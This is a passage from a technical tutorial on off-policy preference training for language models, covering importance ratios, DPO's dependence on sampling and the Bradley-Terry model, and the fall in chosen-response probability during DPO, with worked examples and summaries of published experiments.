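When responses come from a distribution μ other than the policy π, a baseline changes the average update, as the two-response example showed. Even without a baseline, the average update Σ_y μ(y) r(y) s(y) is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. Multiplying each term by the importance ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) repairs both faults, because μ cancels:

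Σ_y μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × (r(y) − b) s(y) = E_π[(r(y) − b) s(y)]

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it is impractical for long responses. If the current policy gives every token 1.01 times the probability that μ gave it, a response of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and outweighs everything else in its batch. At 0.99 per token, the ratio is about 0.00004.

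Random differences between the two policies have a similar effect. Suppose each token's ratio averages 1 under μ, with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other tokens. The squared ratio then averages 1.01 per token and about 21,000 over a 1,000-token response, so it takes roughly 21,000 weighted samples to match one on-policy sample. *Stable Asynchrony* traces the mismatch in nominally on-policy training to numerical error, hardware and differences between the generation and training software.

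Most systems therefore use a separate ratio for each token. *REVO* (2026) points out that such a ratio corrects only the choice of one token after a given beginning, and ignores that the current policy might rarely have written that beginning. The result is biased, although older theory still guarantees improvement when the two policies are close. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that the proof behind PPO's token ratios relies on an advantage for each token. GRPO has one advantage per response, so they ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

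Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) instead takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which turns 21,000 back into 1.01. This controls the variance, but *VESPO* (2026) notes that it is also biased. *VESPO* proposes keeping the whole-response ratio and passing it through a smooth function that bounds each response's contribution. A bounded weight can't equal a very large ratio, so this method also gives up some accuracy for stability.

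### Why DPO can leave the ratios out

At DPO's optimum, the update for each pair averages to zero over the preference labels, so changing how often each pair occurs does not move the optimum. An importance ratio only reweights the pairs, so in DPO it would add noise without correcting the optimum.

This argument holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the language model can represent the optimal policy, and the data cover all responses.

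Suppose the second condition fails because one parameter sets the margin h for two kinds of pair, and judges prefer the first response 73% of the time in one kind and 50% in the other. No single margin fits both. DPO converges to the value of h at which sigmoid(h) equals the average preference in the data, which is 0.47 if the two kinds are equally common and 0.19 if 80% of the pairs are of the evenly matched kind.

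The direction of the first DPO step also changes off-policy. Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats a response drawn from the data distribution μ. The expected first step is then 2β E_μ[(w(y) − ½) s(y)]. On-policy, the ½ is a baseline that leaves the expected step unchanged, and the step follows the gradient of the win rate. Off-policy, subtracting ½ does change the expected step, which generally no longer follows that gradient. DPO's guarantee therefore applies to the policy at the end of training, not to the direction of the first step.

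### Preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Their starting point is the condition for the optimum. For each response i,

Σ_j μ_j (P_ij − sigmoid(h_ij)) = 0

where P_ij is the true probability that i beats j and μ_j is the share of j in the data. The fitted model must reproduce each response's average win rate against the data, but it need not get any single comparison right. To prove the "only if", they put almost all the data on one pair, which forces the model to fit that pair exactly. If the same policy is optimal for every choice of pair, it fits all of them, and the preferences were Bradley-Terry to begin with.

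The optimum can move even when the preferences are not cyclic. Suppose judges prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 95% of the time. These preferences rank a first, b second and c last. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference for a over b and a 95% preference for b over c imply a 97% preference for a over c, so the model can't fit all three numbers. The table gives the solutions to the condition for two datasets, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

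| Shares of a, b and c in the data | Average win rates of a and b | Fitted probability that a beats b | Odds of a to b in the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 56.7% and 61.7% | 44% | 1 to 9 |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 55.5% and 50.0% | 56% | 10 to 1 |

With equal shares, b ranks first because it beats the weak response c by such a wide margin. More labels would not help, since the table is already calculated for unlimited data. Drawing new pairs from the trained policy would help, because that policy almost never writes c. This agrees with a result that Chen and colleagues prove for IPO. When one response beats all others, no fixed sampling distribution always ranks it first, but for any given set of preferences some distribution does.

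Resampling can also prevent training from settling. Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds in which a share λ of the responses comes from the latest policy and the rest from a fixed source. The pooled preferences of the three judges from earlier form a cycle with two-thirds majorities. If the reference and fixed source are both uniform and each round trains to its optimum, Chen and colleagues' condition for oscillation implies that fully on-policy training on these preferences oscillates when β is below 0.38. At β = 0.1, training oscillates once more than 26% of the responses are on-policy.

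To see how common such cases might be, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, judging each pair on a randomly chosen attribute. Of 7,497 sets of four responses, 118 contained a cycle. They simulated training on these tables without a language model, so the oscillations point to a possible problem that the study did not observe in a trained model.

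### Coverage

The number of labels needed to find the optimum depends on the sampler, even when the optimum itself doesn't. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* for log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of features describes each response. They measure coverage by the smallest number C for which the target policy's responses vary at most C times as much as the data do in every direction of feature space. A high C means poor coverage, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target.

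For the hardest starting policies, any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy provably needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to reduce the parameter error to ε. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R bounds the distance to the target. Ignoring constants, C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1 give 100,000 pairs offline and 3,900 on-policy. The proof's constants are large, so only the difference in scaling is informative.

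On-policy training needs fewer pairs because its first batch only has to move the policy close enough to the target that the policy's own samples show the relevant differences more often. Offline training has to get all its precision from a source that rarely shows those differences. On-policy training still needs about C pairs at the start. Kim and colleagues show that mixing in a fixed, specially designed sampler removes this requirement, and that two rounds then suffice. Their construction requires solving a design problem over all responses to every prompt, which isn't feasible for a language model as it stands, but the result supports combining fresh samples with deliberately varied ones.

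### Group-relative REINFORCE as one step on a squared loss

Group-relative REINFORCE is GRPO without the division by σ. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive it without any assumption about who wrote the responses. They start from the KL-penalised objective, but use the current policy π_t as the reference and τ as the penalty's strength. At the optimum, the quantity

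a_i = r_i − τ log π(y_i|x)/π_t(y_i|x)

is the same for all responses to a prompt. This suggests a squared loss that adds up (a_i − a_j)² over all pairs in a group of K responses. It is the loss of Contrastive Policy Gradient extended to groups, except that the reference moves.

Now take a single gradient step from π = π_t. Every log-ratio is zero there, so a_i − a_j is just r_i − r_j, and the descent direction is

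2τ Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j) = 2τK Σ_i (r_i − average reward) s_i

The right-hand side is the group-relative REINFORCE update. With Yao and colleagues' scaling of the loss, the factor in front of the usual average over K responses is 2τ/(1 + τ)². They describe a larger τ as a smaller learning rate, but the factor peaks at τ = 1, so this is true only above that value.

The derivation shows why the update can be useful on old data, since each step reduces a loss whose minimum is the right policy if coverage is sufficient. It gives less support for taking many steps, because the reference moves to the new policy after each one and all log-ratios return to zero. The update therefore never accounts for what the policy has already learned, whereas DPO keeps its reference fixed and its margins accumulate. Yao and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of convergence, and they give an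 example in which the method converges to the wrong policy.

### Three actions and two outcomes

The example has three actions with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Their shares of the data are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the best action is the rarest. The policy is a softmax with one adjustable number, or logit, per action. The average reward in the data is 0.58, which gives advantages of −0.58, 0.22 and 0.42. Multiplying each advantage by its action's share gives average pushes on the three logits of −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042.

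The pushes add up to zero, so for a softmax they don't depend on the current policy. The second logit therefore always rises faster than the third, and the policy converges to the second-best action. From a uniform start, the expected reward climbs from 0.6 to about 0.84 and then declines to 0.8. Importance ratios would correct the direction. For a uniform policy, with its expected reward of 0.6 as the baseline, they would make the pushes −0.2, 0.067 and 0.133, so the third logit would rise fastest.

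If we now train DPO on pairs drawn from the same data, with Bradley-Terry labels, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/β). These values are e^0, e^8 and e^10, so the best action gets 88% and the second-best 12%. This optimum does not depend on each action's share of the data. The table shows how the average push changes as training approaches the optimum, with the DPO figures divided by β.

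| Update | Worst action | Second-best action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, at every step | −0.174 | +0.132 | +0.042 |
| DPO, first step | −0.082 | +0.062 | +0.020 |
| DPO, once both better actions have an implicit reward 0.8 above the worst | −0.002 | −0.006 | +0.008 |
| DPO, at its optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DPO starts in the same wrong direction, pushing toward the second-best action about three times as hard as toward the best one. The most common pair in the data, the worst and second-best actions, dominates the early updates. As the policy learns this pair, the pair's average update shrinks, reaching zero at an implicit reward margin of 0.8. The rarer pairs that contain the best action haven't reached their target margins yet, so they determine the direction from then on. Without the sigmoid weight, the updates would keep their initial direction and DPO would also end at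 the second-best action.

The result depends on β and on which actions the data cover. At β = 1, the best action's probability is only 46%, because DPO maximises penalised reward rather than reward alone. If the best action never appears in the data, its logit does not change, and at β = 0.1 the second-best action ends with a probability of 98%.

### Clipping mattered and token ratios did not

Yao and colleagues draw two remedies from their analysis: limiting how far the policy moves and reweighting the data. Clipping is the usual way to limit the policy's movement. To separate its effect from that of importance ratios, they trained with both, with clipping alone and with neither. The main runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, and others used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on ToolACE, a tool-use dataset. They varied how old the responses were, up to a setting in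 which the initial model generated all of them.

With the standard clipping range of 20%, removing the ratios made almost no difference. Removing the clipping as well made training collapse. Widening the range, so that a token's probability could fall by 60% or triple before clipping applied, sped up learning without making it less stable, except in the fully offline setting. Raising the learning rate with the narrow range did not speed up learning as much. A version that stopped clipped tokens from moving back towards the old policy improved quickly at first but later tended to collapse.

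These experiments are stronger evidence for clipping than against ratios. Clipping at 20% stops most updates before a token's ratio is far from 1, so the ratio has little left to correct. This applies even more to a test of GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the learning curves with and without ratios mostly overlap. That test used clipping limits of 0.06% and 0.08%, and a weight that close to 1 could hardly change the result. Comparing the two versions at the wide range would be a better test. The runs also used only token ratios and length-normalised ratios, which are both biased, and not the exact ratio for a whole response.

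Yao and colleagues interpret other methods as forms of regularisation too. Online policy mirror descent (OPMD), from the developers of the Kimi models, adds a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the data. Each response's coefficient becomes its advantage minus a multiple of its log-ratio, so the coefficient shrinks as the policy makes the response more likely, much as in DPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE, from Meta, lowers the baseline, which amounts to adding some imitation of the policy that generated the data.

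Reweighting the data can help without fully solving the problem. One method multiplies each response's term by the exponential of its advantage. It performed well on GSM8K, and on a larger mathematics dataset it reached higher rewards than GRPO at a similar distance from the initial model. In the three-action example, using the raw advantages, the policy would still put 88% of its probability on the second-best action and 12% on the best, because the weights, which range from 0.56 to 1.52, vary too little to offset a sixfold difference in frequency.

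### Offline, semi-online and online training

Offline training uses one fixed set of pairs, and online training generates new ones at every step. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with the same IPO loss on four public datasets for summarisation and dialogue. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave higher win rates, and its best results were better on all four datasets. The online runs used one set of hyperparameters, while the offline results pooled several sweeps, so tuning can't explain the gap.

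The advantage of online training is somewhat surprising, because the preference model that labelled the online pairs had learned from the same data as the offline policy. Neither wider coverage nor higher-quality responses could explain the gap on its own. Offline policies were better at classifying pairs but worse at writing responses. Offline training did improve when the data was close to what the starting model would write. In the same year, Tajwar and colleagues argued for on-policy data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

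Lanchantin and colleagues tested semi-online DPO, which falls between offline and online training. The model that generates responses receives the latest weights only every s steps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on user requests scored by a reward model. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

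| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.3 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 59.4 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 60.1 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 55.0 |

The sampling schedule mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Offline DPO achieved about half the gain of online training on every benchmark. In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 steps closed this gap to within the noise. For chat, refreshing every 100 steps was unstable, but every 5 or 10 steps worked about as well as fully online training. GRPO trailed online DPO on both chat benchmarks in the table, although it led on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge.

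Part of the chat gap may come from the amount of data. The runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. The online policy trained on new pairs in each pass while the offline policy reused the same ones, though choosing the best checkpoint limits the harm from repetition. A control run with the same number of new pairs, all generated by the initial model, would show how much of the gain depends on generating them with the current policy.

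Kim and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model providing the labels. Offline training, which made three passes over pairs from the initial model, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Training on new pairs in each of three rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. The offline model scored one to two points higher on ARC and TruthfulQA, two question-answering benchmarks.

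On-policy data are not always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that they were three times as effective as static data for Llama 3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that a model first needs varied data to learn a preference and later benefits from high-quality data to refine it. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues found that GRPO adapted to off-policy samples matched or clearly outperformed the on-policy version (*Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). Samples from a slightly older version of the model therefore need not hurt, even for a method derived from the policy gradient, if clipping limits the updates.

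Researchers disagree about whether to update the reference policy between rounds. If the reference moves to the latest policy after every round, K rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/K. In the running example with β = 1, the probability of A would be 40% after one round and 97% after five. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against such updates, and Chen and colleagues prove that the updates eventually concentrate the policy on one response when preferences are consistently ordered. However, Lanchantin and colleagues found that response lengths in mathematics were more likely to collapse when the reference stayed fixed. Concentration is less of a problem when answers are simply right or wrong, but it reduces variety. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell sharply.

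### When to resample pairs

The following checks help to decide whether a DPO run needs new pairs, and from which source.

1. Compare the dataset with what the policy now writes. Measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to the dataset's responses and to its own fresh samples. If the gap widens during training, the pairs increasingly describe text that the policy wouldn't produce.
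2. Judge fresh samples alongside held-out pairs. If accuracy on the pairs keeps rising while the samples stop improving, resample. Tang and colleagues found little correlation between the two.
3. Check that the policy can produce a good response at all. For prompts on which it almost never does, keep human-written answers or those of a stronger model.
4. Check the labels on new responses before training on them. A reward model can be wrong about text unlike its training data, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length.
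5. Test the Bradley-Terry model on a few triples with repeated labels. The log-odds of a over b and of b over c should add up to those of a over c. If they clearly don't, the mix of responses affects the target, so draw most pairs from responses that the deployed model is likely to write. Keep some from a fixed source in case the preferences are cyclic.
6. Start with a long interval between refreshes, such as 100 steps for mathematics or 10 for chat, and shorten it only if judged quality improves. REINFORCE without clipping needs fresh samples at every step.
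7. Spend more labels on the first and last rounds. Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests that the first batch must make up for poor coverage and the last one determines the final precision.
8. Decide separately whether to update the reference, because moving it has an effect similar to lowering β.

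## Checking what happens to the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses

A small enough DPO step on a pair with chosen response w and rejected response l increases log π(w|x) − log π(l|x). This difference can grow because the chosen response becomes more likely, or because both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls further. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through this difference, so the same increase lowers the loss by the same amount in both cases. In practice, the chosen response often loses probability during DPO training, and the responses that gain probability may be worse.

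### Three responses with shared features

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and a log-linear policy uses two features for each. The chosen response w has features (1, 1) and probability 0.3, the rejected response l has features (1, 0) and probability 0.3, and a third response z has features (0, 2) and probability 0.4. The pair in the dataset contains only w and l.

In a log-linear policy, the score of a response is its features minus the policy's average features, here (0.6, 1.1). This gives

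s(w) = (0.4, −0.1), s(l) = (0.4, −1.1), s(z) = (−0.6, 0.9)

The score difference s(w) − s(l) is (0, 1), so the update raises the parameter for the second feature and leaves the first unchanged. A small step changes each response's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of its score with (0, 1), which is −0.1 for w, −1.1 for l and +0.9 for z. The margin grows by 1, yet the chosen response becomes less likely. The third response, z, becomes more likely because it has twice as much as w of the feature that separates w from l.

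Further training on the pair makes this worse. At β = 0.1, the target margin for a reward difference of 1 is 10 nats. At that margin, the chosen response has a probability of 0.00003 and the third response has nearly all the rest.

The chosen response's probability cannot fall in this way if every response has its own independent logit, because the same update then changes log π(w) by 1 − π(w) + π(l), which is always positive. In the example, the three changes would be +1, −1 and 0. A proof that treats the policy as a table of independent logits therefore does not show whether a neural network will keep the chosen response likely.

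For any policy, the first-order change in log π(w) is proportional to

s(w) · (s(w) − s(l)) = ‖s(w)‖² − s(w) · s(l)

The chosen response loses probability when the inner product of the two responses' scores exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's score. In the example, the inner product is 0.27 and the squared length is 0.17. The inner product can be the larger of the two only if the rejected response's score is longer than the chosen response's, which is more likely when the rejected response has more tokens or less probable ones.

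On-policy training would also sample the third response, z. Suppose z and l have reward −1 and w has reward +1. REINFORCE would draw z 40% of the time, and its average update would be (0.24, −0.06), which raises log π(w) by 0.10 and lowers log π(z) by 0.20 per unit of step size. The update also raises log π(l) by 0.16 at first, because l shares a feature with w, but l is then sampled more often and its negative reward lowers its probability. With a fixed pair, z is never sampled, so no term in the update opposes the rise in its probability. The KL penalty in RLHF would also count this rise, but DPO measures change from the reference only on w and l.

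### The push on an improbable response

In an on-policy average, each response's term is weighted by its probability π(y|x), so a response that has become rare hardly affects the update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives this as the reason REINFORCE can safely use negative rewards on-policy. With a fixed dataset, the rejected response appears in every epoch, however improbable it has become, and the pair weight depends only on the margin.

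Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −170 and that of the rejected response from −140 to −200. This widens the margin by 10 nats, so at β = 0.1 the pair weight drops only from 0.5 to 0.27. An importance ratio relative to the reference policy would multiply the rejected response's term by e^(−60), or about 10^(−26). *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, likewise finds that DPO's weight is often too weak to suppress the push on "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already handles well.

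Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed where the lost probability goes. When an update lowers the probability of one option in a softmax, every other option's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The table shows the effect on four possible next tokens, as the first-order change in log-probability per unit of step size.

| Rejected token | Probabilities of the other three | Changes for the other three | Change for the rejected token |
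|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.40) | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.40, +0.30, +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Unlikely (0.05) | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 | +0.23, −0.18, −0.23 | −1.33 |

When training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely, only the model's most likely token gains probability and the rest lose it, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Lowering a likely token instead raises all the alternatives. The squeezing effect partly explains the advantage of on-policy pairs, since the model's own samples are more likely to have a high probability.

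Where both responses continue the same text, the positive push on the chosen token cancels this effect on the other tokens, as in the table of independent logits. After the responses diverge, the rejected tokens follow text that is not in the chosen response, so the negative push acts alone. Because the model's parameters are shared, this push also affects its predictions for other texts.

### How often the chosen response loses probability

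Some decline is normal. If the reference policy imitates the chosen responses so well that they resemble its own samples, the average change in their log-probability is

E_{π_ref}[log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

which is never positive. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) notes that Rafailov and others predicted a decline in 2024 by treating the policy as a Q-function, an estimate of future reward. Ren and Sutherland found that the decline was larger when supervised fine-tuning had lasted longer, as this calculation would suggest.

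Ren and Sutherland's experiments used 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and UltraFeedback, with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked rephrased versions of both responses, and found that almost every tracked response became less likely during DPO. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This text need not be a good or even coherent answer, and they suggest that the growing concentration of probability on such tokens explains why models trained for too long repeat phrases.

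In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To rule out explanations based on long responses or conflicting examples, they trained on one prompt at a time with single-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

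| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

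The response with the opposite meaning gained probability when the preferred and rejected responses were similar. As in the three-response example, subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can favour "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the downward pressure on the preferred token grows with the inner product of the two tokens' output vectors, and with how closely the difference between these vectors aligns with the vectors of other likely tokens.

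For longer responses they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H(y) be the sum, over the tokens of a response, of the internal vectors from which the model predicts the next token. The score is

H(w) · H(l) − ‖H(w)‖²

This has the same form as the condition on the scores above, with H in place of s, but needs no gradients. When models were trained separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the probabilities of chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in low-scoring groups. Edit distance, an earlier proposed similarity measure, did not predict the decline. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

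Their most worrying result came from training models to refuse unsafe prompts. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train, and preferred refusals to answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The pairs were on-policy at the start but were not resampled during training, so the harmful answers that became more likely were never added to the data as rejected responses.

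Displacement also appears in ordinary preference training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examined all 92,900 chosen summaries in a training set and found that many had become much less likely after one epoch of DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses became much less likely on held-out data too.

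Displacement may do little harm in open-ended chat, where many responses are good, and Razin and colleagues accept that it is often benign there. The risk is greater in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct and displaced probability can easily go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and lists several studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse.

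### Unequal coefficients

Most remedies replace DPO's equal and opposite coefficients with an update a s(w) − b s(l), where a and b differ. To first order, the chosen response gains probability if

a/b > s(w) · s(l)/‖s(w)‖²

In the three-response example, the threshold is 0.27/0.17, or about 1.6. The table gives the example's changes in log-probability per unit of step size for several choices of a and b.

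| Coefficients of s(w) and s(l) | Chosen | Rejected | Third | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (DPO, up to scale) | −0.10 | −1.10 | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| +1.2 and −0.8 (baseline lowered by 0.2) | −0.01 | −0.77 | +0.59 | +0.76 |
| +1.3 and −0.7 (baseline lowered by 0.3) | +0.03 | −0.61 | +0.43 | +0.64 |
| +2 and −1 (added likelihood term) | +0.07 | −0.83 | +0.57 | +0.90 |
| +1 and −0.5 (rejected response tapered by half) | +0.04 | −0.42 | +0.29 | +0.45 |
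| +1 and 0 (chosen response only) | +0.17 | +0.27 | −0.33 | −0.10 |

A moderate correction can stop the chosen response's probability from falling while the third response's probability still rises more. The corrections also change where training converges. At DPO's optimum, the update averaged over preference labels is zero because the chosen and rejected responses have equal coefficients, and changing only one coefficient generally makes that average nonzero.

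*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) keeps the full coefficient for each positively rewarded response and multiplies the coefficient for each negatively rewarded response by the importance ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1. A rejected response therefore has less influence as its probability under the policy falls, so the objective is bounded above. The objective would again be unbounded if negative examples had any fixed positive minimum weight.

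The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on 16 of its own solutions to each GSM8K problem, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its solutions no longer contained a readable answer. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO on pairs of the same solutions did better than either, but much worse than TOPR.

To use tapering in DPO, one could multiply only the rejected response's coefficient by min(1, π(l|x)/μ(l|x)), where μ is the model that wrote the response. This requires μ's log-probabilities, which a dataset of other models' responses may lack. The taper is also abrupt for long responses. If each of 200 tokens is 1% less likely under π than under μ, the taper cuts the coefficient to 13% of what it would otherwise be.

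With rewards of +1 and −1, lowering the baseline from 0 to −0.2 gives coefficients of +1.2 and −0.8. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a table of independent logits, that if the baseline is below the average reward in the data, the trained policy improves on the one that produced the data and can keep several responses. Once the baseline reaches that average, the policy generally converges to a single response, which may not be the best one.

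With rewards of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, a dataset with one of each per prompt has an average reward of zero, so REINFORCE without a baseline is exactly at this transition. DPO starts with the same coefficients, but its weight on each pair shrinks as that pair's margin grows.

A lower baseline also helps in the three-action example from the previous section, where REINFORCE ended on the second-best action when its baseline was the average reward, 0.58. With a baseline of 0.3, Arnal and colleagues' formula gives a policy that takes the second-best action 91% of the time and the best one 9%. If each round's policy generates the data for the next, the odds of the best action rise by a factor of 1.4 per round, and it becomes more likely than the second-best after eight rounds in total.

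They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the MATH dataset with rewards of +1 and −1. An older copy of the model, refreshed every 250 steps, generated eight solutions per problem. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward of the eight solutions. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable, but lowering it further slowed learning. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a less clear benefit in a comparison with GRPO on stale data. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.4% to 48.4%, but accuracy fell on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

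Yao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues interpret lowering the baseline as adding imitation. In a preference pair, this imitation applies to both the chosen and rejected responses. For example, lowering the baseline by 0.2 adds 0.2 to each response's weight, changing +1 and −1 to +1.2 and −0.8.

**An added likelihood term.** Adding −α log π(w|x) to the DPO loss raises the coefficient of the chosen response from c to c + α, where c = β sigmoid(−h), and leaves that of the rejected response at −c. In the example, the chosen response gains probability only if α exceeds 0.59c, which is about 0.03 at the start of training with β = 0.1. Because c shrinks as the margin grows while α stays fixed, the added term has more influence later in training. Once the pair weight sigmoid(−h) has dropped to 0.05, an α of 0.03 is six times c, and training is mostly imitation of the chosen response.

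In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores worked better, raising refusal rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used a length-normalised DPO loss plus a likelihood term and reports little decline in the probabilities of the chosen responses, but it has no run without the term, so it does not establish that the term was responsible.

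Two other remedies keep DPO's coefficients. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary one before DPO, and 69% after both models had four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 60% after DPO. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead compute each gradient after slightly perturbing the model's output layer. In their runs with GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, this raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability.

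### Keeping the negative examples

Training on the chosen responses alone would avoid any problem caused by the negative term, but it shrinks the margin in the last row of the table above. Imitating w strengthens the feature it shares with l, so the rejected response gains even more than the chosen one.

Keeping negative examples also helped in larger experiments. In the TOPR experiments, training only on correct solutions was stable but gave clearly lower accuracy on GSM8K than training that also used incorrect ones. The negative examples helped most on problems that the model had rarely or never solved. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared many methods on small artificial problems and on two preference datasets. Methods that lower the probability of some responses, or sample from the current policy, generally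 did better than purely supervised ones. The advantage was greatest when the reference policy assigned low probability to the best responses.

The best balance depends on whether the algorithm tapers the negative term. With TOPR, accuracy peaked when positive examples had 10–20% of the total weight, and dropped markedly above 50%. For balanced pairs, 10% corresponds to coefficients of +0.2 for the chosen response and −1.8 for the rejected one, and 20% to +0.4 and −1.6. This is the opposite of Arnal and colleagues' advice, probably because TOPR's negative terms fade as they take effect, so it can start with strong ones, whereas those in Asymmetric REINFORCE don't fade this way. Weighted REINFORCE makes the balance an explicit setting by giving correct responses a reward of +λ and incorrect ones −1, as *AGPO* (2026) describes it.

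The right balance may also change during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the DPO gradient into its positive and negative parts and measured whether each moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved the model towards those responses early in training, and the negative part did so later. Removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered win rates, so a part can be useful even while it moves the model away from its final responses.

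Their controlled DPO multiplies the positive part by 2(1 − λ) and the negative part by 2λ, and raises λ from 0 to 1 during training. Averaged over three seeds, it beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval for each model tested. This schedule starts with no negative part, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing this part early does harm. A gradual change may work better than an abrupt removal, but the comparison does not establish this.

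### What to log

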